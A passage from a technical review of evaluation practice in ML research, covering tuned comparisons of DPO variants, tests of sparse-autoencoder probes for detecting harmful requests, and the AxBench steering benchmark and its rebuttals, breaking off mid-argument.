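Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss, usually claiming that they beat the original. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods, including DPO, using about 651 GPU-days of compute. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each method, and in most cases three or four learning rates for each value. They chose the best settings using scores from the test benchmarks, which probably inflated the results, but they did so for all eight methods.

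Most of the differences between methods shrank or disappeared. On a summarisation task with a three-billion-parameter model, every method won between 87% and 93% of comparisons with reference summaries. There was no clear ranking of methods on general instructions with the same model either.

One difference did remain at a larger size. DPO and three of the variants are pairwise, meaning they train the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. The other four are pointwise and raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and the pointwise methods won 13.5% to 17.3%. A random division of the eight methods into two groups of four would have a 1 in 70 chance of putting the four best in the pairwise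 group. The same split appeared on a different model with seven billion parameters. So equal tuning removed most of the claimed advantages but left one that depends on the idea behind the loss.

The study also rescued ORPO, a method that combines preference training and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, in a single stage. The original ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of user requests, while DPO won 23.4%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues did the fine-tuning first and then applied only the preference part of ORPO's loss, it won 24.1%. In a separate experiment, adding a tunable $\beta$, which ORPO had lacked, improved it further. A defender could say that the loss function was good and the original recipe made it perform worse. A critic could answer that much of ORPO's appeal was doing everything in one stage, which the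 repaired version no longer does. The dispute resembles the one over Adam with an enormous $\epsilon$.

ORPO's results are also a reason to be cautious about isolated low scores. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, ORPO averaged 2.12 on a three-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 6.33 before any preference training, while the other five methods scored above 6.2. But ORPO did about as well as DPO on a Llama model of the same size in Gorbatovski and colleagues' summarisation test, so a failed run or a bad setting is a more likely explanation than a flaw in the method.

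Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and five runs per method. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for the 19 comparisons. SimPO, which does not use a reference model, was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points.

Li's result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because every method ran at fixed default settings. SimPO ran at $\beta = 0.1$, but its best values in Gorbatovski and colleagues' searches were between 0.5 and 2, so its defenders can blame a specific setting. The lack of a significant winner also doesn't show that the methods are equally good. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference wasn't significant in the corrected test, so the experiment could have missed gains that users would care about.

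Li also found that the code for shuffling the training data ignored the random seed, so supposedly independent runs could be identical. Li fixed the bug and retrained five of the main methods at this size with three working seeds each, and their ranking stayed the same. But 12 of the 20 methods in the larger comparison had ended training with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, which makes it doubtful that the five runs were independent.

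Rankings may also depend on the size of the model. In Li's experiments, SimPO ranked last at the smaller size but first at seven billion parameters, where it scored 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. It did better partly because its answers followed the required format more reliably. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the five methods Li tested at the smaller size scored within 0.54 points of one another.

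Plain DPO is therefore a strong baseline, and no variant has shown a consistent advantage over it across models and tasks. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tried four alternatives to DPO for writing product reviews, found no consistent improvement, and used plain DPO for the remaining experiments.

New variants keep appearing with claims of small gains. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that its own variant won 25.15% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 24.60% for DPO. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments with a model of the same size, the standard error of such a win rate was more than one point, so a gap of 0.55 points could easily be noise. The new variant's 3.7-point lead on Arena-Hard is less likely to be noise, but whether it reflects a better loss function depends on how thoroughly the researchers tuned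 DPO.

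## Probing: researchers who tested the excuse before publishing

The common suspicion that critics gave up too early is less plausible when they helped to develop the method and tried to explain away their own negative result before publishing it. Two teams did this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in early 2025. Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested them on 113 other tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that the outcome was discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win".

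The two results are not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, and both had helped invent two commonly used SAE designs. Both teams also relied mainly on SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, at layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A problem with those SAEs or that layer could have affected both studies.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

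An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up many accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in its training data. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if those latents stood for concepts such as danger or violence, a sparse probe should ignore most of these accidental differences and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

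They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from other sources for the final test. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to trick a model into answering a request it should refuse. The final test used different jailbreaks from those in training. The team also made harmless prompts that kept the alarming words, so a probe that had learned only to spot those words would fail. In training, for example, a prompt might ask how many words a harmful request contained, and in the final test it might ask the model to repeat the request in capitals.

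The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

To test their suspicion that the SAEs needed chat data, the researchers retrained some from scratch on it and fine-tuned others. They tried resetting some latents before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones were "already taken", and added the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data. None of these variations clearly beat the others. Fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

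Implementation problems explained about half of the SAEs' disadvantage, so publishing the first result would have made it look about twice as large as it was after the fixes. The other half remained after every fix the team tried, although they warn that their measurements may have been too noisy to show which fixes were better.

To test the possible objection that they had picked the wrong latents, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which doesn't require picking any. The table shows how much AUROC this probe lost compared with one trained on the original activations.

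| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The losses on unfamiliar prompts suggest that the SAE discards information that matters for recognising harmful intent. Fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of what was lost. A loss of 0.039 means that the probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions ranks about one pair of harmful and harmless prompts in 25 the wrong way round, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. The choice of latents can't explain this loss. However, the information may still be in the reconstructions, and the probe may have learned a different direction from them that transfers less well. Running the ordinary probe on the reconstructions without retraining it would help to separate these explanations.

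The ordinary probe scored 0.999, so SAEs had almost no room to beat it, and no change to the SAEs could fix that weakness in the test. They could still have tied, and Nanda later wrote that he would have been happy with a result that was close but worse.

Google DeepMind's team decided to give research on improving SAEs lower priority. They described their probing results as disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited Kantamneni and colleagues' findings, failed attempts to remove knowledge from models with SAEs, the steering results in *AxBench*, and known flaws in the latents. The few successes they knew of were mostly on narrow or artificial tasks. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and said they might return to the research if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

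### What SAE probes add to a researcher's options

Kantamneni and colleagues tested a broader claim by asking how much a researcher who already had the usual kinds of probe would gain from adding SAE probes. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another.

The usual probes were of five kinds, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and the team tried ten hyperparameter settings for each. Call this set of methods $P$, and let $P'$ be the same set with SAE probes added. For each dataset, the researcher picks the method with the best validation score and reports its test score. The benefit of SAEs is

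$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(P') - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(P).$$

Adding an SAE probe to the available methods can make results worse, because the probe may do well on the validation data by luck and be chosen over a better method. The team called this design the "quiver of arrows" because it tests whether an extra method helps someone who already has several.

To build an SAE probe, the researchers ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained logistic regression on them. They used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average performance.

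The team had expected this, because an SAE loses some information and an ordinary probe with enough data doesn't need much guidance. They hoped that SAEs would help under four harder conditions:

- **Little data:** as few as two training examples.
- **Unbalanced data:** as few as 5% of examples in one class.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Unfamiliar data:** test examples changed in some way, for instance by translation into another language.

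SAE probes brought no average gain in any of the conditions. They also did worse than the baselines in direct comparisons, so the selection rule was not the reason. In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the team dropped the selection step and compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe.

Some of the team's choices favoured SAEs. They decided which SAEs to use and how many latents to keep partly by looking at test scores, and they chose SAEs with a high L0 because those made better probes. When several methods tied on validation data, which happened often with few examples, they broke the tie in favour of the SAE probe. Their choice of layer favoured ordinary probes, because they used layer 20, where those probes did best on average. A repeat on Llama 3.1, with SAEs from a different team and a different layer, also showed no benefit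 from SAE probes, but it didn't include tests on unfamiliar data.

An SAE probe can fail even when it uses a sensible latent. In one task, which was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room", a latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. The team translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

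They also tested one of the explanations Smith and colleagues had listed, that misleading latents were to blame. They had one language model describe the top eight latents for each of three tasks and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latents helped on two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but not on the third. These gains were much smaller than the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar data. On the "living room" task, the latent ranked most relevant was the one that did not respond to French.

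### Gains that disappeared

Several early results looked good for SAEs, but Kantamneni and Engels report that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard on the baseline or the scoring.

In the simplest case, SAE probes seemed to win on some noisy datasets when the team took the higher of the two methods' test scores on each one, but a score can be higher by luck. When the team used validation data to choose between the methods, they couldn't reliably tell which would do better, and the gain disappeared.

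SAEs also seemed to be unusually good at exposing faulty datasets. On the task of identifying whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text, a latent that appeared to respond to punctuation did surprisingly well. The team found that the AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Nanda then suggested running the ordinary probe over a large collection of other text to see what it responded to most, and that was mostly punctuation too.

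The team still found SAEs more convenient for this work, because public tools already describe the latents. They also thought the ordinary probe might miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most useful for the task.

CoLA is a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. For 1,000 of the sentences, a vote by three language models contradicted a quarter of the official labels. On the sentences that the vote showed to be mislabelled, one latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. It would therefore be useful for finding suspicious labels, but the two methods were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

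The most instructive reversal came from probes that read the whole prompt, whereas most of the study used only the activation at the last token. The Anthropic researchers whose SAE probes had a slight advantage took each latent's highest value across the text, and did the same with each number in the raw activation vector for their baseline. This identical treatment put the baseline at a disadvantage, as a shared learning rate did to one method in the comparison of LoRA and PiSSA. A latent often has a meaning of its own, but a single raw number usually doesn't, so its highest value gives a probe little information.

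Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baseline a better way to use all the tokens. If $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, their attention probe computes

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}} .$$

The probe learns both vectors. The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe looks for there.

| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | SAE win rate |
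|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens, chosen on validation data | Last token or all tokens, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

A team that had stopped after the middle row could have reported a ninefold increase in the SAE win rate. More than half of that increase came from comparing an SAE probe that read every token with a baseline that read only one. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the team describes a sample of 60 datasets, but no whole number of wins out of 60 gives these figures, whereas 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 do. The final drop may therefore depend on only about five datasets. Even so, SAE probes lost on more than 90% of the datasets once both sides could use all the tokens.

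### Replies about execution

Some critics of these studies accept that probing is a reasonable test of SAEs but object to how the researchers ran it. Further experiments could settle most of these objections.

A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh argued that using one layer for every task is unfair to SAEs. A model might represent a concept in one or two directions at layer 12, but only as a faint pattern across many directions at layer 20. An ordinary probe at layer 20 can still combine those directions, while a sparse probe limited to 16 latents can't. The commenter proposed adding versions of each method at several layers to the set and using validation data to choose among them. A respondent defending the study agreed that the fixed layer "favours probes somewhat over SAEs", but expected it to make little difference.

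The experiment would take little extra work, because Gemma Scope already includes SAEs for the other layers. If the fixed layer were responsible for the weak results, the benefit from SAE probes should rise when researchers choose a layer for each task, for both the SAE probes and the baselines. The objection is weaker against DeepMind's result, because an ordinary probe could detect harmful intent almost perfectly at layer 20. The information was therefore present at that layer, though a few latents might capture it better at another.

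Later studies have not run this experiment. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes for spam and dishonesty with very few positive examples. For the spam task on Gemma 2 they used layer 20, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found it best for ordinary probes. That choice favoured ordinary probes in the original study, and it carried over into the new comparison. They also used a single layer for every other model, and they call a search over layers a crucial next step.

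In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) reported the most favourable later result for SAEs. At OpenAI, they trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and fine-tuned it on 7.7 billion tokens of chat data, so the complaint about missing chat data doesn't apply. They compared several layers, found that one about three quarters of the way through the model worked best, and used it for all their other experiments. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews.

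SAE probes on the whole text generally beat ordinary probes on the last token. Film reviews were an exception when training data was scarce, apparently because most of the useful information was already at the last token. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when a developer has the budget to train an SAE but not to run the model again with a question about each text.

But they did not include an attention probe as a baseline, so their result doesn't show that the advantage came from the SAE rather than from reading the whole text. They did try taking the highest value of each raw activation, which didn't help the ordinary probe. In two of the four comparisons, SAE probes also did worse on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes that scored the same on familiar data. Adding an attention probe to this experiment would show whether a large SAE trained on chat data changes the conclusion.

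Another reply is that better SAEs would have won. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a newer design on the same 113 datasets, at layers 12 and 20. The new SAEs clearly beat older ones on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. This comparison was only between SAEs, so it doesn't show whether SAE probes would now add anything to ordinary probes. It suggests that another year and a half of work on SAEs had brought little improvement on this test.

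People deciding whether to use SAEs now have to choose among existing ones, and a defense that relies on SAEs nobody has trained yet can't be used to predict how those will perform. Future SAEs may still do better, and defenders can also point to particular settings, such as a wrongly chosen L0.

### Replies about what was tested

Other replies question whether we should expect even a good SAE to win. The commenter who objected to the fixed layer argued that even an ideal SAE, one that found every concept a model represents with no reconstruction error, could lose. The model might not represent the answer to a task as a direction at any layer. For example, it may compute whether one sentence follows from another only when asked. Or the answer might combine many simple concepts, too many for a sparse probe to include. In either case, an ordinary probe could still produce a decent answer from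 weak cues.

Both teams largely accept this. Kantamneni and colleagues write that even the model's true concepts might give only a mild advantage, and they suggest testing probes on simple models whose concepts are known. Smith and colleagues say they became less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested the question on artificial data. They generated a list of concept strengths $c$, most of them zero, and mixed them into a shorter activation vector $x = Dc$, where each column of $D$ is the direction of one concept. The task was to tell whether the first concept had a strength above 0.5. The final test used combinations of concepts that were absent from training. For example, if the first concept always occurs with the second in training, a probe may learn to look for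 the second and then fail when the first occurs with the third instead.

Given the true directions, the team searched for the sparse list $h$ that best explained each activation vector, by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dh\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1 ,$$

where the last term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values in $h$. A classifier trained on these lists was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. With up to 500 concepts, an older method that had to learn the directions from data scored 92%, against 83% for an ordinary linear probe. With many more concepts it learned poor directions and fell behind. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the ordinary probe at any size.

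To find out why, the team then kept a trained SAE's directions but replaced its encoder with the search above, which ran separately for each input. This barely helped, because the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

These results weaken the claim that even ideal concepts would not help, but only for tasks like this one. The task was built so that the answer depended on a single concept, and the ideal-SAE objection is that real tasks may not be so simple. The successful method also used a slower search, whereas an SAE makes a single pass through its encoder. On Gemma 2's real activations, where nobody knows the true concepts, the older method averaged 95.8% across eight datasets, the ordinary probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. Those tests used familiar data because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text. Building one would be the obvious next step.

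Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a related argument about the DeepMind result. Nanda had presented the experiment as a test of whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiment instead tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. If so, the negative result would show a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where Marks saw little reason to expect it to help.

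Nanda answered that the probing result was only part of the case against SAEs, which also included other failed applications and known flaws in latents. He also argued that anyone who justifies SAEs by their usefulness should expect them to work on a task as important as detecting harmful intent. If linear probes succeed and SAEs don't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. The size of the gap between the two methods suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad.

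Marks is right on the narrower point that if harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts, an SAE that leaves it out describes the model correctly, and its low score is not evidence against that description. Nanda's two explanations include this possibility. But Nanda's answer still justifies the team's decision about its priorities, because a team looking for a practical detector of harmful requests has good reason to use the linear probe even if the SAE is faithful to the model.

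Marks's objection is about what losing to an ordinary probe would mean, so more probing experiments of the same kind can't settle it. Data with known concepts can help, because researchers can vary how well a method recovers the concepts and check whether its probing score rises and falls accordingly. In the artificial data of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the older method beat the ordinary probe when it recovered the concepts well and lost when it didn't. Probing was therefore a fair test of the decomposition in that data, though again only for a task that depended on one concept.

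Marks also said he would accept a version of the experiment in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones the probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on only three tasks, with a language model in place of the person, and found small gains. A larger trial with human judges could still give a different result.

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested changing the task to predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it. The model's notion of a harmful request may be close to the benchmark's but not the same. A probe trained on human labels will learn the human notion, while an SAE should find the model's. If this mismatch explains the SAEs' poor results, sparse probes should come closer to ordinary ones on the new task. If the gap stays as wide, defenders can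 no longer blame the human labels.

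## Steering: the AxBench result and its rebuttals

An SAE that adds little to a linear probe might still be good for controlling a model, because steering uses the decoder's directions and doesn't depend on how well the latents classify text. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, tests steering. Defenders of SAEs have since published several replies to its result, most of which change how researchers pick or describe the latents.

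Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models have written a short description of each latent in many SAEs. They sampled 500 descriptions, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling", for each of four layers, 10 and 20 in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 20 and 31 in the nine-billion-parameter one. The SAE had a candidate latent for every concept, because the team steered with the latent that the description came from. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. Generating these examples cost less than a cent per concept.

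### Three ratings and one score

GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rated every steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it addressed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any of them is zero.

In one example from Jørgensen and Hansen, a model with an alcohol latent turned up correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then warned the user about drinking too much. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. In another, with a China latent turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. A low average therefore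 usually means that many answers failed outright. For example, a method would average about 0.165 if one answer in six scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

These are the main results, with the two layers of the larger model shown separately because most of the replies concern that model:

| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 | Average, all four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes a prompt asking for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
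| LoReFT | A small trained change to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | A small trained addition to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained to detect and steer | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | The latent that the description came from | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
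| Linear probe | The probe's direction | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

The SAE lost to difference of means, an old and very simple method, as well as to ReFT-r1, the team's own invention. Any extra work the team put into ReFT-r1 therefore can't fully explain the SAE's poor result. Unequal tuning can't explain the SAE's gap to prompting either, because the team tried 14 strengths per concept for the SAE and had no strength to tune for prompts.

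Wu and colleagues also tested several possible explanations for the SAE's weak steering. To see whether they had used the wrong latent, they searched the whole SAE for the one that best separated their labelled examples. This raised the average AUROC for detecting a concept from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Evidently, a latent that detects a concept well does not always produce it well. They also measured each latent's maximum activation on their own data, which changed the scale of the steering strengths, but this made little difference.

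AxBench also tested clamping, or fixing the latent's activation at a set value, which averaged only 0.088. That score is odd because a latent is inactive on most tokens, and on those tokens clamping should do the same thing as adding the latent's direction. The formula in the paper's appendix may explain this. It subtracts the value the latent has before the encoder applies its bias and activation function, which can be a large negative number when the latent is off. Subtracting it would push the model hard even at a low setting, which fits the paper's observation that low settings affected the answers much as high ones did. If the code followed the printed formula, the clamping test was faulty. The main SAE score would stand either way because it came from adding the direction.

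Wu and colleagues thought the descriptions were partly to blame, since Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract ideas. They suggested repeating the test with better descriptions, which their critics later tried to do.

### Latents that change the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that people choose latents using the wrong evidence. A latent's description usually records which text activates it, but steering depends on what it makes the model write. One latent in the study activates on the word "primary", but turning it up made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Turning up a latent for hair, by contrast, produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

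Their output score measures this effect. They compare the latent's decoder direction with the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the latent up strongly and find whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, they compute

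$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p .$$

The output score is $P$ with the latent turned up minus $P$ without it. The bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so the score is roughly how much the latent raises the probability of one of its own tokens. The hair latent scored 0.81 and the "primary" latent 0.000005. In both Gemma models, scores were near zero in the first half of the layers, and high scores were mostly in the last third.

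Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench on the larger model and dropped the latents with low output scores:

| Latents kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140, but their own scores were already higher before filtering. That difference accounts for about 29% of the total gain at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

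Arad and colleagues suggest that the head start came from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. They had also changed the judge, to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the way they set the steering strength. Another likely cause is the order in which they combined the ratings. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five test answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer is rated 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives both answers zero, so the average is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2, even though neither answer both includes the concept and follows the instruction. On the same ratings, averaging first can never give a lower score than AxBench's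 method.

The comparisons with other methods are therefore unreliable, because the authors copied those methods' scores from the original paper. They conclude that filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, by 0.470 to 0.401. But unfiltered SAEs rose to 0.387 under the new scoring, and ReFT-r1 might have risen too. The authors also write that filtered SAEs reached 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20, but that figure is relative to LoRA's 0.602. Filtered SAEs reached only 87% of ReFT-r1's score and 51% of prompting's.

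Filtering also removes a concept from the SAE's average when its latent fails the threshold, but the published averages for prompting and LoRA still include that concept. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method.

Even so, the output score seems to identify latents that steer well. In a separate test, Arad and colleagues found that removing the same number of latents at random did not significantly improve results. That test counted how often the steered text contained a latent's 20 tokens, so it measured nearly the same thing as the output score. The gain in AxBench ratings is better evidence, because the judge rated the text without the token list.

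### Ninety SAEs

In October 2025, a second reply, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), proposed another way to pick latents. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six levels of sparsity on three models, and found only a weak correlation between how interpretable an SAE's latents are and how well it steers. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE also steered better. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and disappeared for the densest.

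Their selection rule looks at how much a latent changes the model's confidence in its next token. In the version they used, the change is

$$\Delta C = \log \frac{p_{\max}}{p'_{\max}},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the likeliest next token and $p'_{\max}$ is the same quantity with the latent turned up. A latent with a large change in either direction is a candidate, whatever its description says.

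| Latents used | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 sampled | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The gains over the output score in this table are 41%, 37% and 13%, so Wang and colleagues must have averaged in some other way to get the 52.52% they report.

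A bigger problem is how they chose the latents to report. For each SAE, they formed several groups from the two ends of the ranking, some with only one latent, steered with each group and kept the one with the best steering score. A group can score best by luck. Suppose the scores of single latents on the smaller Gemma model are normally distributed with a mean of 0.133 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Picking two latents at random and reporting the better one would give an average score of about 0.25, nearly double the mean. To rule out luck, the team would need to choose random groups of the same sizes and keep the best of those too.

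The table supports the claim that some latents steer much better than others. It has no row for prompting or fine-tuning, so it is not evidence against AxBench's ranking of methods.

### New labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen made the most ambitious attempt. They discarded the machine-written descriptions and relabelled the latents using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts with terms such as "baseball" and "mlb". They used 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law.

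For each post, they measured the fraction of tokens on which a latent was active and treated the latent as predicting a tag when the fraction passed a threshold. They then scored how well the latent matched the tag:

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)} .$$

$TP$ is the number of posts where both the latent and the tag indicate the topic, $FP$ the number where only the latent does, and $FN$ the number where only the tag does. The fraction of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and the team set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. This weighting favours latents that are active through much of a post, which suggests that they track its main topic.

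They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score of at least 0.001. From the remaining pairs, they kept the 50 best matches. They then steered with 20 strengths and 20 instructions per pair, using some of the instructions to choose the strength and the others to score it.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each latent and say that AxBench used one value for all. But Wu and colleagues write in AxBench that they also chose the strength separately for each concept, so that choice can't explain the difference in scores.

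On several forums, the relabelled latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (roughly 0.6 on the larger model), but prompting still scored higher. The team also steered with 100 random latents under their original Neuronpedia descriptions and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's, so a bug in the original code is unlikely to explain the low SAE score. The improvement came from the team's choice of latents and labels.

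The new labels may have helped only because they name simpler concepts, which are easier to write about and to judge. "Baseball", for example, is a simpler request than "terms related to programming errors and error handling". Prompting also improved clearly with the new labels, which fits this explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen respond by comparing only the concept ratings, since the other two ratings don't depend on the label. SAE steering was far behind prompting on this rating with Neuronpedia's descriptions, and the gap mostly closed with the new labels. If the judge had just found the new labels easier, both methods should have gained and the gap should have remained. This is a good argument, though ratings stop at 2, which leaves less room for improvement in a method that already scores well.

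They also guarded against over-tuning. They adjusted the settings by hand, checking the concept ratings after each round, which Fregonara and colleagues warn can inflate a result. But they did this only at layer 32 and on seven of the eleven forums, and the method also worked at layer 17.

In another test, the team removed the output score from the pipeline and chose latents only by when they were active. The results got only slightly worse. This seems to conflict with the findings of Arad and colleagues, who reported that a latent's activations do little to predict how well it steers. Layer 17 is also only about 40% of the way through the model, a depth at which Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero. The two results could both hold if a topic latent in a middle layer influences the rest of the answer through later layers without making any particular next token more likely, an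 effect the output score would miss.

The ablation also ruled out L0 as an implementation excuse. Jørgensen and Hansen tried SAEs with high and low L0, and it made little difference. A defender could have blamed L0 because AxBench had used SAEs with a fairly high L0, and Wang and colleagues had found that interpretability was a better guide to steering in sparser SAEs.

Some of their objections concern the judge. When they amplified a latent for ornithology, the model wrote that Walt Disney began life as "a rather plain, mousey-looking bird", and the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge was biased towards particular methods, although the students rated some answers more generously than the judge did. Mistakes like the Disney one probably lower the SAE's score, but nobody has shown that they lower other methods'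 scores any less.

Jørgensen and Hansen report that the pipeline didn't steer Llama 3.1 well with the public SAEs for that model. Those SAEs may be worse, or the pipeline may suit Gemma better, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### A latent that steers, or the concept someone asked for

The larger difficulty is that the two teams asked different questions. AxBench starts with a list of concepts $C$, finds a latent $f_c$ for each and averages the steering scores $S$. Jørgensen and Hansen start with the latents, look for labels that fit, and average over the set $Q$ of the best pairs:

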